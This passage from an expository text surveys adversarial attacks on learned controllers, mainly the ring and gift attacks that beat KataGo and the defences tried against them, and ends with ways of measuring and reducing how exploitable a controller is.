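| Retrained on both pushes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The controller now does almost four times as well against the adversary it trained with, but its true worst case is five times as bad, and the next adversary can produce it just by learning the alternating push. Retraining on that push alone would lower the gain towards 0 and make the steady push effective again, so the controller would cycle like the rock-paper-scissors program.

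Training on both pushes gives a gain of 1, the best possible, because one of these two pushes is always the worst an adversary can do to this plant. A controller that withstands both can therefore withstand anything the adversary can do. Nobody has a comparable list of worst-case attacks for a walking robot or a Go program.

The adversary also needs the right goal. Shi and colleagues first tried a zero-sum reward, which rewarded the adversary for whatever reduced the controller's reward. That adversary made the robot walk badly but did not make it fall. A fall ended the run, and so ended the penalties for bad walking, which meant the adversary scored higher by keeping the robot upright. When they rewarded the adversary for falls instead, it made the robot fall.

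### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go should be a good place to look for a learned controller that nobody can exploit, because the best programs are far stronger than any human, they train against opponents who are trying to beat them, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. KataGo was the strongest publicly available program when Wang and colleagues attacked it in 2022. It learns by self-play and chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations, and more search makes it stronger.

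Wang and colleagues trained their attackers in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query KataGo's network for its likely moves in any position and use them to plan ahead, but had no access to the network's weights. Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules that Go programs use. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

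They repeated the attack on the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

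This attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beat KataGo, and KataGo beat professionals, which is the kind of cycle that was supposed to fade as players improved.

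Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win none. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

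KataGo's code had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Openness helped afterwards, because KataGo's developer, David Wu, could confirm both weaknesses and start training against the ring.

### Three defences and their new attackers

From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games (0.08% at first) began from positions where the ring was already forming. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and by May 2023 it was winning 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

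In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. They did this because KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. The new program reached roughly the level of top professionals.

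The table shows how often new attackers beat each program, depending on how many positions the program examined per move. A dash means the main results give no figure for that combination.

| Defended program | Attack | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% |
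| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. The attacker led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. Every other attack used some form of the ring. KataGo's developer, in a comment on the blog post *Beyond the Board*, also classes the attack on the transformer and the one trained separately after the nine rounds as attacks on a ring-shaped group.

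People find these attacks easy to stop. Against most versions of the ring, a player only has to capture the small group inside before the attacker captures the ring. Against the attacker trained separately after the nine rounds, a player only has to avoid filling the last empty point next to their own group. Amateurs can make the right choice practically every time. The programs learned to handle the shapes they had trained on, but an attacker could defeat them again with a slightly different ring or a different group inside it. Training on more examples therefore did not teach them the general idea that a person picks up from a few.

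Each defence still stopped or greatly weakened the attacks it had trained on, and some new attacks became much less effective when the program searched more. For example, against the program trained for nine rounds, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% as the search grew eightfold. The training also made that program weaker in ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo from which it started.

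Most attackers needed between 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train the program they beat. The transformer was an exception because its own training was short. Within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, and a defender who has to find each attack before training against it needs enough for both.

### Where the Go case stands

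Because the transformer also lost, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that they all misjudge. The type of network may still matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They played it against the original ring attacker from 24 openings in which a ring had already begun to form. The attacker succeeded in 24% of games, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network of similar size. However, the attacker had trained against KataGo and was not retrained against the new network. KataGo's own first defence passed a similar test and then lost to a retrained attacker.

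KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, describes the new network as significantly stronger in its announcement *Transformers are here*. The network may still be vulnerable to a newly trained attacker, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the ring attack first beat it.

A match in July 2026 shows the difference between outplaying a program and exploiting it. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). In the second game he protected his lead by simplifying the position early and playing the endgame precisely. Shin needed two extra stones to win by good play, whereas the researcher who used the ring had beaten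 an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine.

The ring may still work. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the strongest programs by playing chaotically and pretending to be hopeless. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his claim that this works even with a nine-stone handicap. His description fits the attacks that researchers found, but a player's remark is weak evidence about any particular version of a program.

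### Between a failed attack and a proof

A successful attack gives a lower bound on how exploitable a controller is, but a failed attack proves almost nothing by itself. A worst-case guarantee gives an upper bound that no attack can exceed. In the small plant with a gain of 1, both bounds equal an error of 1. Gleave and colleagues note that methods for verifying controllers, or for building ones that provably withstand an adversary, are practical only in simple settings where the adversary can vary few things. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many for anyone to calculate a perfect strategy.

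Without a proof, researchers can still measure how hard a controller is to attack. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring the least computing power an attacker needs to train a policy that beats the controller at a chosen rate, which is close to what Timbers and colleagues suggested for exploitability. For an attacker who wants to win half its games, this is never more than the computing power used to train the controller, because a copy of the controller wins half its games against the original. If the attack takes much less than that, the attacker has found a shortcut. But any measured figure can only fall as people invent better attacks, so it may overstate the controller's security.

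Several methods may narrow the gap between known and possible attacks. One approach is to find more varied weaknesses with less effort, so that the controller can train on more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which finds weaknesses without training an attacker. It searches for a varied set of situations that a policy handles badly, not only the worst one. A related method, MAESTRO, chooses the opponent and the surroundings together when it sets training tasks, because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain surroundings.

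Another approach replaces plain self-play with training that aims at a saddle point. Some methods keep a population of different opponents, so that a controller is less likely to forget how to resist an old attack while learning to resist a new one. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which has been used to beat professional poker players, keeps regret low at every decision in the game. Its average strategy provably approaches a saddle point in two-player zero-sum games, but the method becomes impractical in games with very many situations. Another method that approximates a saddle point has worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10¹⁷⁵ times as large as Go's. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest such methods for Go, though they require more computation.

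Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the controller keep learning while it is under attack. All the attackers in these studies trained against a frozen policy, so they could make as many attempts as they wanted against an opponent that never changed. A controller that learned from its defeats would change between attempts. But Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers normally test a safety-critical controller and then freeze it, so that further learning cannot introduce new faults. If engineers let a self-driving car keep adapting to its attackers, they would have to accept that its controller was no longer quite the one that had passed the tests.
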